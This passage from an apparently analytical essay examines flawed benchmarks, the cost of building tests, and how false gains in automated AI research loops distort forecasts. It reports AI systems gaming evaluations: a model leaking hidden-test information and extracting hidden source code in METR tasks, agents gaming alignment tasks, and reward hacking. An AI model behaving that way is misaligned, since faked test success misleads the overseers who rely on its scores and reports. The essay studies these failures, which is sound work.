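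Some of the errors were found because models gave correct answers that were marked wrong. Epoch AI reports in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that it found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and that the model should have received credit for both. This method works only once models are good enough to solve the problems correctly. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site and secondary source, says that AI also assisted the full review.

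The errors make it hard to say how much models improved. GPT-5.4 Pro answered 18 of the 48 private problems correctly, or 38%. If no model could have got credit on the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, those 18 came from about 30 sound ones, a rate near 60%. That assumption is extreme, since a wrong solution can still lead to the right final answer, but some of the rise from 38% to 98% may be due to the corrected answer key.

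Faulty items also don't help a loop tell two candidates apart, so a test of 350 problems with 42% unusable distinguishes candidates about as well as a test of 200 sound problems. If the laboratory repairs its test during a search, it also has to rescore the current best candidate before comparing it with new ones.

Tests that accept bad work do more damage to an automated research loop than tests that reject good work, because the loop can exploit the errors. METR's study of SWE-bench Verified found such errors only because the projects' maintainers read the AI-written fixes one by one.

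### Harder tests and what they cost

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic reasoning tests as text-only, easy to grade, short enough for an expert to finish in hours, and limited to tasks on which experts beat AI. It proposes dropping at least one of these conditions. Tests that do so are far from saturated, but they take more time and money to make.

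*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, September 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 math problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked the ones he considers both important and difficult from the 652 still unsolved on his website, which catalogues the questions posed by Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, using at most $300 of computing and 72 hours per problem.

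This design removes several causes of a test becoming useless early. Nobody knew the solutions in August 2026, so there was no answer key to steal. The proof checker is built to withstand attempts to cheat. Epoch AI expects solutions to enter training data eventually. It plans to drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest, so the test will shrink as mathematicians and AI systems solve more of the problems.

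The benchmark is so hard that it is almost useless for a research loop, though. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models, and only GPT-6 Astra solved anything, two problems out of 68. To show that a modified agent is better, using a sign test at the 5% level, the new agent would have to solve at least five problems that the old one missed and still solve the original two. Each run costs about $20,000, so testing a hundred candidates would cost $2 million, whereas autoresearch can test that many in one night on one processor.

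The result also depends on the budget. In further attempts with more money and different setups, Astra solved three more of the problems, each at a cost above $300 and in only some of its attempts. These attempts brought total spending above $220,000. A model may also find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to formalize.

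Evaluations with long tasks also take human time to make, because people have to do the tasks first. METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes this measure as already saturated. To extend it, METR needs longer tasks and human completion times for each.

ARC Prize's payments to its testers give a rough lower estimate of the cost of such timing. About 500 members of the public played ARC-AGI-3 for $115 per 90-minute session (about $77 an hour), plus $5 for each game they completed. They got through about nine games a session. If each person attended one session, ARC Prize paid them at most about $80,000, the cost of three of its runs of Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

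A 16-hour task takes 96 times as long as one of those games. At the same hourly rate, timing three people on one task would cost $3,680, and timing them on a hundred tasks would cost $368,000. The full cost would be higher, because skilled programmers charge more than members of the public and these figures exclude writing the tasks, checking the graders and paying people who give up. A large laboratory could easily pay this, but it would have more trouble finding 4,800 hours of skilled work for each new test.

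People also do most of the work of inventing tasks. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of game environments, with thousands of levels, that human game designers made by hand.

### Faster sources of test items

A rolling benchmark takes new items from work that people are doing anyway, such as programming contests or bug reports in open-source projects. Items that appear after a model's training cutoff cannot be in its training data, and the evaluators don't have to pay anyone to write them. But new items arrive slowly. A source that yields ten usable tasks a week provides about 40 a month, and a score of 50% on 40 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. Waiting a year gives 520 tasks, but by then the oldest have public solutions. Difficulty also varies from month to month, so the research loop has to run the candidate and the incumbent on the same batch.

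Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April. If the same happens in contests and code, rolling tests that draw on them will contain more and more items that a model helped to write, and a related model may find those items unusually easy.

A program can generate tasks by filling in a template with random values and computing the answers. These tasks are almost free, and a loop can draw new ones for every candidate, which removes adaptive overfitting to particular items. A generator could have supplied the tens of thousands of configurations that Gallego's kernel loop needed. But every item shares the generator's structure, so an agent that learns the template will score higher on all future items too. Generated tasks therefore protect well against luck but do little to prevent shortcuts. They suit narrow goals, such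 as writing a sorting routine, where the template covers nearly everything a user would want.

Forecasting questions ask about events that have not happened yet, so there is no answer to leak. If these questions take three months to resolve, however, an automated research loop could complete only four rounds in a year. Using past events removes the wait, but only for models that stopped training before the events, and only if the agent cannot search the web. Forecasting questions can therefore be used to check a finished system, provided that forecasting depends on the ability the loop was meant to improve.

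AI systems can write test items or help write them. In the Erdős set, 50 of the 68 problems already had Lean statements, and Epoch AI had AI write the other 18. Those 18 passed a first review, but Epoch AI says it has no Lean experts and is looking for outside reviewers. The proof checker cannot catch a mistranslated statement, because it checks only whether a proof proves the statement as written in Lean. If a mistranslation made a conjecture false for some trivial reason, a model could disprove the faulty version and get credit for the real problem.

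When the same model family writes the tests and does the research, the test writer and the research agent may also share blind spots, so the tests could miss the agent's errors. But it would be unfair to compare AI-written tests with an ideal test, since expert mathematicians produced a problem set with errors in 42% of its problems.

Newly published text is by far the most plentiful source for a loop that trains language models. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The average difference over n tokens then has a standard error of 0.5/√n. To detect a gap of 0.005 nats, the margin in OpenAI's small-model contest, at three standard errors, the loop needs

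n = (3 × 0.5 / 0.005)² = 90,000 tokens,

about the length of one novel. Tokens in the same document are related, so a careful laboratory would use several times as many from many documents. That is still a tiny part of what people publish each day, and the loop could use a new file for every experiment and never reuse one.

New text solves the problem of overfitting to a validation file that has been reused too often. It does not reduce the random variation between training runs, and validation loss remains a weak proxy for capability, especially for new forms of attention. Automated research loops can therefore generate new loss measurements as needed, but tests of what a model can do remain scarce.

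### Whether AI will also speed up test-making

Wen and colleagues conclude from their weak-to-strong experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to "designing evals", meaning metrics that agents can raise for a long time without overfitting. Their experience supports this, since the agents gamed two of the three tasks, so only one was left for the main search.

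In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, and his colleague Tom Adamczewski argue that saturation is less alarming than it seems and that AI can speed up the making of benchmarks. Some results support their view. Coding agents cheaply converted existing benchmark tasks to the SplitBench design, and Arcadia Impact's agents built harder tests of their own.

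Most of this evidence is about converting and checking tests after people had decided what to measure. Bloom chose the Erdős problems by his own judgement of what matters in mathematics, and AI translated some of them. Wen and colleagues had trouble with the earlier step of foreseeing how a score could stop reflecting its goal, and there is much less evidence that AI does that well. An agent that is good at finding shortcuts should in principle be good at auditing tests for them. BenchJack's audits are some evidence of this, but they covered weaknesses in the scoring software more than quirks in the data.

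The two views disagree about how many hours of human work each sound test item takes (h/s in the formula above), which a laboratory could measure. If AI cuts the work per draft from ten hours to two but the share of sound drafts falls from 60% to 12%, the laboratory needs as many people as before to produce the same number of sound items. Low conversion costs show only that h has fallen, which does not settle the question. The laboratory would also have to recheck a sample of items a year later, because FrontierMath's first error estimate was too low by a factor of six.

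A laboratory could also test this directly by running the same loop many times, judging half of the runs with AI-written tests and half with human-written tests, and then scoring all the winners on a sealed test that neither group of test-writers had seen. If the winners did equally well, that would strongly support Burnham and Adamczewski's view, at least for that kind of task. If the runs judged by AI-written tests showed larger gains on those tests but did worse on the sealed test, the pace of progress would still depend on human test-writers, as Wen and colleagues expect.

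## What false gains do to forecasts of automated research

Forecasts of automated research usually combine three estimates: how fast AI systems are becoming more capable, how much they already speed up research, and how much faster research gets as the systems improve. False gains can distort all three. When agents cheat on a benchmark, the capability trend looks steeper than it is. A laboratory that counts worthless results as progress will overestimate the speed-up. And when gains do not carry over to the next model, better AI produces less further progress than forecast.

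### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Many forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the result depended on how it counted the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
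|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task disallows as cheating. On one task, Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

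METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the longest tasks take a person about a day, so the test can't measure a horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

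If the horizon doubles every four months, choosing the 270-hour estimate over the 11.3-hour one changes a forecast by about 18 months. The statistical uncertainty in the lowest estimate, from 5 to 40 hours, is equivalent to 12 months of progress.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for predicting research output, since a laboratory gains nothing from an answer obtained by cheating. But it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on the trend, so it can't be used as evidence that the trend continued.

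A constant rate of cheating distorts a forecast less than a growing one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports that METR reviewed models from early 2026 and judged at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks over eight hours illegitimate. Suppose a model appears to complete half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 1.5-hour tasks, and that its success rate falls smoothly with task length. If 16% of its successes are false, its real 50% horizon is about 7.4 hours, which puts it roughly three months behind where it seemed to be. If the share stays at 16%, every model is about three months behind and the slope of the trend doesn't change, but if the share grows, the measured trend is too steep.

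METR's measurements have not become easier since. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Laboratories' figures on AI-led research

Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. It had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress by then. The two findings are compatible because the index measures who leads the work, not how much the work achieves.

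OpenAI made a similar claim that month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's definition covers what an agent can finish, but not how many of the finished results hold up later.

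A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Spending is an input to research, so the chart cannot show whether research sped up.

METR's newer estimate of Anthropic's pace is higher. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised if the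 true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Anthropic had published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with the model Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Those are also the tasks that a research loop can optimize most easily. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR could also be underestimating progress if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

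Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the details could help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research and says it is hard to tell by how much.

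Other ways of measuring the speed-up produce very different estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, wording and coarse questions.

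Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and his estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents write more code to do the same thing, part of the eightfold rise is a false gain.

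Epoch AI asked AI judges how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an engineer working without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built different things.

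### A simple discount model

False gains are one possible reason a twelvefold rise in reported productivity might come with a twofold rise in pace. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not taken from any published forecast.

Take as the unit of time however long a team without agents needs to make one real improvement. In that time, agents produce m claimed improvements. A share v of the claims is real, and a person spends c units of time checking each one. Producing and checking the claims takes 1 + c·m units of time and yields v·m real improvements, so the real speed-up is

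v·m / (1 + c·m)

With v = 0.7 and c = 0.1, agents that produce claims 10 times as fast speed up research by a factor of 3.5. If they produce claims 100 times as fast, the factor is 6.4, and it cannot exceed v/c, or 7. The table shows how the speedup changes with the assumptions.

| Share real (v) | Checking time per claim (c) | Speed-up at m = 10 | Speed-up at m = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
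| 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 6.4 | 35 | 70 |

The value of 0.7 is the share of Gallego's kernel gains that transferred, and it comes from one study of one kind of work. The table suggests that once agents are fast, the time spent on checking matters more than the share of false gains. At m = 100, cutting the share of false gains from 30% to 10% raises the speed-up from 6.4 to 8.2, while cutting the time per check to a tenth raises it to 35.

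The model unrealistically assumes that every improvement is equally large, that checking catches every false claim, and that people wait for the agents to finish before they check anything. If agents and checkers worked at the same time, the speed-up would be 7 at both m = 10 and m = 100, but the limit would not change.

Laboratories can also spend less time on each claim by checking many at once, as Karpathy did with his 20 or so changes. Or they can accept some false gains, which did little harm in Sun and colleagues' forest-land experiment.

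With m = 12 and v = 0.7, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.9 if c is about 0.29, meaning that checking a claim takes about 29% of the time it once took to make an improvement. Anthropic's polls and METR's estimate would then both be right. This is only a consistency check, because careless poll answers or a shortage of computing power for experiments would explain the gap equally well.

### When the real share falls

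As a loop keeps working on the same problem, the share of its accepted changes that are real improvements probably falls, even if the agent and the test get no worse. Suppose that 5% of an agent's proposals are real improvements, that the test detects all of them, and that 2% of the useless proposals pass by luck. Out of 1,000 proposals, the loop accepts 50 real improvements and 19 false ones, so 72% of the accepted changes are real. Once the easy improvements are gone and only 1% of proposals help, that share falls to 34%. If only 0.1% help, it falls to 5%.

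The next table compares a fixed share of 0.7 with one that starts at 0.7 and halves with every 100 claims.

| Claims so far | Real gains, fixed share | Real gains, falling share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 200 | 140 | 76 |
| 400 | 280 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 101 |

If the share of claimed gains that are real stays fixed, faster agents keep adding real gains. If that share falls, total real gains never exceed about 101, and faster agents only reach that limit sooner. At m = 100 and c = 0.1, the speed-up starts at 6.4 and falls to 0.8 after 300 claims. By then the team progresses more slowly than it did without agents, because it spends so much time checking false claims.

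Progress can also run out when every gain is real. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can only reach the lower part of the tree. In their model, the share of apples still on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

where λ is the share within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds apples. Suppose 40% of the apples are within reach and agents find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The cheapest plan is then to pay for agents until they have found five sixths of the low apples, or a third of all apples, and then switch to people.

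Cunningham and Shetty conclude that each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress and then quickly runs into diminishing returns. They estimate that the March 2026 jump was worth about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, and they call their reading of the evidence very loose. Two of the AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, while Muon, an optimizer invented by people, cut it by 21%.

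METR later tested six AI models on the speedrun, starting from a highly optimized record and spending up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far. METR estimated that human researchers' improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed, so $10,000 would pay for roughly 4%.

A laboratory can tell the two kinds of slowdown apart by comparing the loop's own score with a private test. If real improvements have run out and the test is reliable, both scores flatten. If the gains have become mostly false, the loop's score keeps rising after the private score stops. Karpathy thinks all the adjustments that his loop found are real improvements, but Cunningham and Shetty note that they included changes to the random seed, which can help only by luck.

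New AI models, new tests and new human ideas can all raise the share of gains that are real. A fall in that share therefore most weakens forecasts that assume agents can keep working on the same problem without any of these.

### What forecasters assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's April 2026 forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August update added two ways of estimating the date, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

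The group gives coding uplift the most weight. Its simplest forecast extrapolates the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, so a twofold speed-up counts as 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

The group doesn't apply a separate discount for false gains. The table shows what one would do to Kokotajlo's estimate.

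| Assumption | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | 21 |
| Only 70% of the present excess is real | 24 |
| Only half of the present excess is real | 26 |
| The false share keeps growing, so the real excess doubles every seven months | 30 |

Discounting present uplift by half adds only one doubling time to the forecast, while a modest slowdown in real growth adds almost nine months. The group relies on the same arithmetic when it interprets staff surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The forecasters think employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth rate is still informative unless the bias has been increasing, which in the discount model means assuming that v is fixed.

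Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, questions that assumption. He writes that weak "epistemics and alignment" may delay automated coding. He thinks the uplift trend should already reflect these weaknesses, because they have held uplift down so far, but it could slow if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill. The model gives a 70% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030, and Halstead lowered this to 60%, partly for this reason. Eli Lifland also lengthened his forecast, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data.

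Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that the three methods give similar dates. Revenue offers some protection against false gains, since customers pay for what a model does, not for its test scores. However, the forecasters chose the parameters themselves and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. After METR's November report, they updated their forecasts again, towards shorter timelines, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

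*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents the feedback from better AI to faster research as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If a 1% better model makes research 0.5% faster, and 1% faster research improves the next model by 0.6%, the product is 0.3. Whether progress accelerates depends on such products around each feedback loop. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

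False gains would enter a forecast through the effect of better models on algorithmic progress. In a July note for METR, two of the economists wrote that this is the most uncertain link. They call their parameter estimates "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In the discount model, the elasticity of the real speed-up with respect to m is 1/(1 + c·m), so a constant v does not affect it. If 30% of claims are always false, progress is slower, but 1% more claims still means 1% more real gains before checking. Checking lowers the elasticity. With c = 0.1, it is 0.5 at m = 10 and 0.09 at m = 100. If v also drops by 13% each time m doubles, the elasticity at m = 10 falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

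*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a related condition, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of further progress. Improvements compound when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. The paper proposes measuring, among other things, how effectively improvements carry over into successor systems. A loop whose discoveries work only on the small model used in the search would do badly on that measure.

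The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, he estimates that the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. According to a summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he relied on OpenAI data showing that AI automates only short pieces of research, on diminishing returns, and on the lack of visible acceleration. METR's November estimate weakens the last point, at least for Anthropic's index. Because Naam uses data from actual research work, his estimate already includes some of the discount that benchmark forecasts omit. If the loop is as weak as he thinks, a further 30% discount would hardly change his conclusion.

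Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argued in November that benchmarks increasingly overstate what AI can do in practice. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend in METR's chart predicts. This is the most direct evidence that the gap between scores and real work is widening. But researchers may give agents harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if ability were rising quickly. A failed task also differs from a false gain, because the researcher may notice the failure at once.

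### The case for a large discount

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would mostly get better at their own evaluations. In Reed's view, models become good at what they can practise, and companies lack the data to let them practise most kinds of work. Simulations would not fill the gap, because automated researchers can't tell whether a model has improved at a skill without real results. Some information, such as what customers want, does not exist until people use the product. Reed expects superintelligence in most fields to require slow and expensive deployment in the real world.

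His evidence includes METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. But he makes an exception for coding, because the code in the training data is the work itself and not just a description of it. His argument therefore supports heavily discounting forecasts that extrapolate from automated AI research to expertise in medicine or war, but it is weaker against the claim that AI will speed up AI research.

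That claim has a smaller version of his problem, because AI research is only partly coding. Experts rejected agents' papers on open-ended questions even when the engineering worked, and the speed-up METR estimated is for well-specified tasks. If research depends increasingly on choosing good questions, a loop could double its pace on the index while research as a whole speeds up much less.

### The case for a small discount

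A laboratory can remove many false gains before building on them by testing its agents' work on private data instead of trusting the score the agents see. Agents improved published scientific models on test data that researchers had withheld from them, and Srikanth and colleagues' agent reward hacked less after a loop had selected it on hidden data.

Deployment gives stronger evidence where the goal is to save time or computing. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and improves code. Google reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of Gemini's training by 23%, and that its scheduling method recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. In another example, an AI method beat the best human version of a GPU kernel by more than 15%, and the engineers who designed the task judged the result legitimate.

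Lowering c is the most valuable change in the discount model, and automated checking could do it. Proof checkers show how much checking can be automated in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that current AI does well, where a persistent agent can make many easy discoveries. But no equivalent checker exists for the claim that a training method will help at scale. Testing such a claim takes a large training run, so automation would save people's time but not the computing cost.

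Forecasters disagree partly because their forecasts cover different kinds of research. Run time and computing costs support a small discount for false gains, while open-ended research supports a larger one. They also disagree about whether the faster pace appears outside the tests that laboratories optimize. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Anthropic's index with Epoch AI's public one. He suspects that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. If both indexes and private tests of real research tasks showed progress doubling, a large discount would be hard to defend.

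Laboratories could also measure v and c directly. Every quarter, they could retest 100 random changes that their loops had kept, using new data at production scale, and record the hours people spent checking. If 70% were real improvements, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, so a fall to 55% in the next quarter would be just detectable. A stable share of real improvements and falling hours would support the forecasters who apply no discount. A falling share would mean that recent growth rates overstate how fast research will speed up.
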